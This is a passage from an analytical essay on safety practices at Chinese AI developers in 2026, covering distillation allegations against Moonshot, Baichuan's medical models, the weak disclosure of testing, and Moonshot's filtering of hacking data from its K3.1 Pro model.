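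Lambert's argument about timing answers the charge about Fable 5 well, but not the February allegation, which concerned older Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's weaker hacking scores. That would make sense if Claude had refused to demonstrate hacking and K3 had therefore learned less of it, but uneven scores are weak evidence of copying.

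If the February allegation is true, copying was a reckless way to save effort, because it gave the US government a reason to restrict Chinese models just as Moonshot's foreign revenue was growing. Officials suggested such restrictions in July. A shortage of cash is an unlikely motive, since Yang had told staff weeks before Anthropic's announcement that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan. Copying also saves time and chips, which Moonshot lacked much more than money.

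### Baichuan's medical models

Caution is part of what Baichuan sells. A chatbot's errors are more serious in medicine than in casual use, because if it misses a dangerous symptom, a patient can die and the supplier can lose its contract with a hospital. Baichuan therefore has a commercial reason to find errors before its customers do, even when money is tight.

Baichuan trained M2 with a simulated patient that sometimes left out important details, which rewarded the model for asking another question instead of guessing. M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that includes conversations in which the right response is to send someone for emergency care. It missed about two-fifths of the available marks, and the average doesn't show whether it lost them through minor omissions or dangerous advice, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

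Baichuan's AI paediatrician worked in expert consultations alongside doctors, who could catch its mistakes. The risk grows if patients use a medical model on their own. Baichuan hopes to list in 2027 and has a reason to seek these patients, because they would bring in more revenue than a few hospitals. The Chinese industry commitments single out healthcare as a field where companies should test their models carefully, but Baichuan was not among the first to sign them.

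### What the founders have said

Yang Zhilin gave his fullest known remarks on trust in AI in a February 2024 interview. Asked about making models explain their answers, he said the underlying issue was trust, and that explanations would be unnecessary if a model almost never invented facts. He expected larger scale and the right data to solve the problem. His remarks concern reliability, but a perfectly reliable model could still help a criminal, so greater scale alone would not address the weakness that testers later found in K3.

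Yang also said he wanted to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's approach to business. Moonshot's conduct up to K3 fits that aim, since it pursued capable models and then customers.

Yan Junjie has been more willing to sign safety pledges on MiniMax's behalf, but when he spoke to investors in August 2026 he treated cybersecurity as a promising market. He may well have meant defence, but the ability to find flaws and repair them can also be used to exploit them. A company that sells security tools has less reason to remove that ability from its models, as Moonshot was about to do.

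In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what experts heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying rules rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. They tended to define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and gave little priority to the possibility of losing control of it. If that is accurate, Yang's outlook was fairly typical.

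### Why disclosure was weak

Lack of money is a poor explanation for how little the companies did on safety. Ten safety testers paid 1.5 million yuan each would have cost Moonshot 15 million yuan in 2024, less than three days of Kimi's reported advertising spending that October.

Richer companies also disclosed little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk disclosure at Alibaba and Meta, both of which could have paid for extensive testing. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July, but CAISI found that the company had published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

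Scarce computing is a better argument, and several people at the Shanghai conference made it to Graylin. They said American chip controls leave Chinese developers with less capacity for testing. The amounts matter, though. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Even at Moonshot's full price for output, $15 per million tokens, the computing would have cost no more than

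10 × 100 × $15 = $15,000.

Building the network and interpreting the results require extra resources, but a test like this would hardly have delayed K3. Chips become a real constraint when a developer wants to train a second, safer version of a large model.

Small teams may have contributed, since Moonshot's 300 or so staff had a lot to do before each launch. But ByteDance had many times as many employees and was still only setting up a new safety department in autumn 2026, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

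Regulation fits the pattern better. The companies put effort into political content, which the government checked, while K3 had weak protection against hacking, which the government largely did not check. Regulation can't explain everything, since the Future of Life Institute placed Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as the Chinese companies it graded. Founders' beliefs probably explain some of the rest. Tests for misuse were cheap, and a founder who thought misuse was a serious danger would have run them without waiting for a rule.

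Pressure to survive may also have shaped those priorities by rewarding quick launches over testing, but Alibaba was not at risk of bankruptcy and had much the same priorities.

### Moonshot weakens a model

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro model is the best evidence that the company became more cautious after its 2026 funding. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from both the original training material and the later reinforcement learning, while keeping the model's general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

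The filtered model missed 19 points in every hundred, twice as many as the 9.5 missed by the unfiltered one. Moonshot accepted a lower score in a skill that customers might pay for. It must also have used scarce computing power to build the comparison version, though it may have trained only the final stages separately. It published both numbers, so readers can see how much difference the filtering made.

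The improvement has limits. K3.1 Pro still outscored its predecessor on the same test, so Moonshot increased the hacking ability available to anyone with enough chips when it published the weights in November, though by less than it might have. The test was Moonshot's own, and its disclosure covered hacking but not the biological information that had prompted its investigation a month earlier.

New money probably made the filtering easier, but the timing suggests other causes. Moonshot already had the May investment when it released K3 without such filtering. The British and American test results, accusations from Washington and the September investigation all came between K3 and K3.1 Pro. China also proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware and finding software flaws, but only about a week before Moonshot's announcement. Filtering has to happen before or during training,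 so Moonshot must have begun before the proposal appeared. It could have expected something similar, since newspapers had reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models.

Other Chinese developers were moving the same way. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages that September, and ByteDance's safety department followed. Z.ai had been a listed company since January and ByteDance had been rich for years, so a shared change in outside pressure explains the timing better than the companies' finances do. Lawfare expects Chinese rules on hacking ability to tighten further, because the Party would dislike the embarrassment of criminals using Chinese models.

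Baptista reports that Moonshot also has a stated policy for future releases, under which it aims not to publish the weights of any model that would be better at hacking than the best existing models. This limit rises as those models improve. If American companies keep building stronger hacking models and selling them only with safeguards, Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model every few months, with no way to recall any of them, and still keep to its policy.
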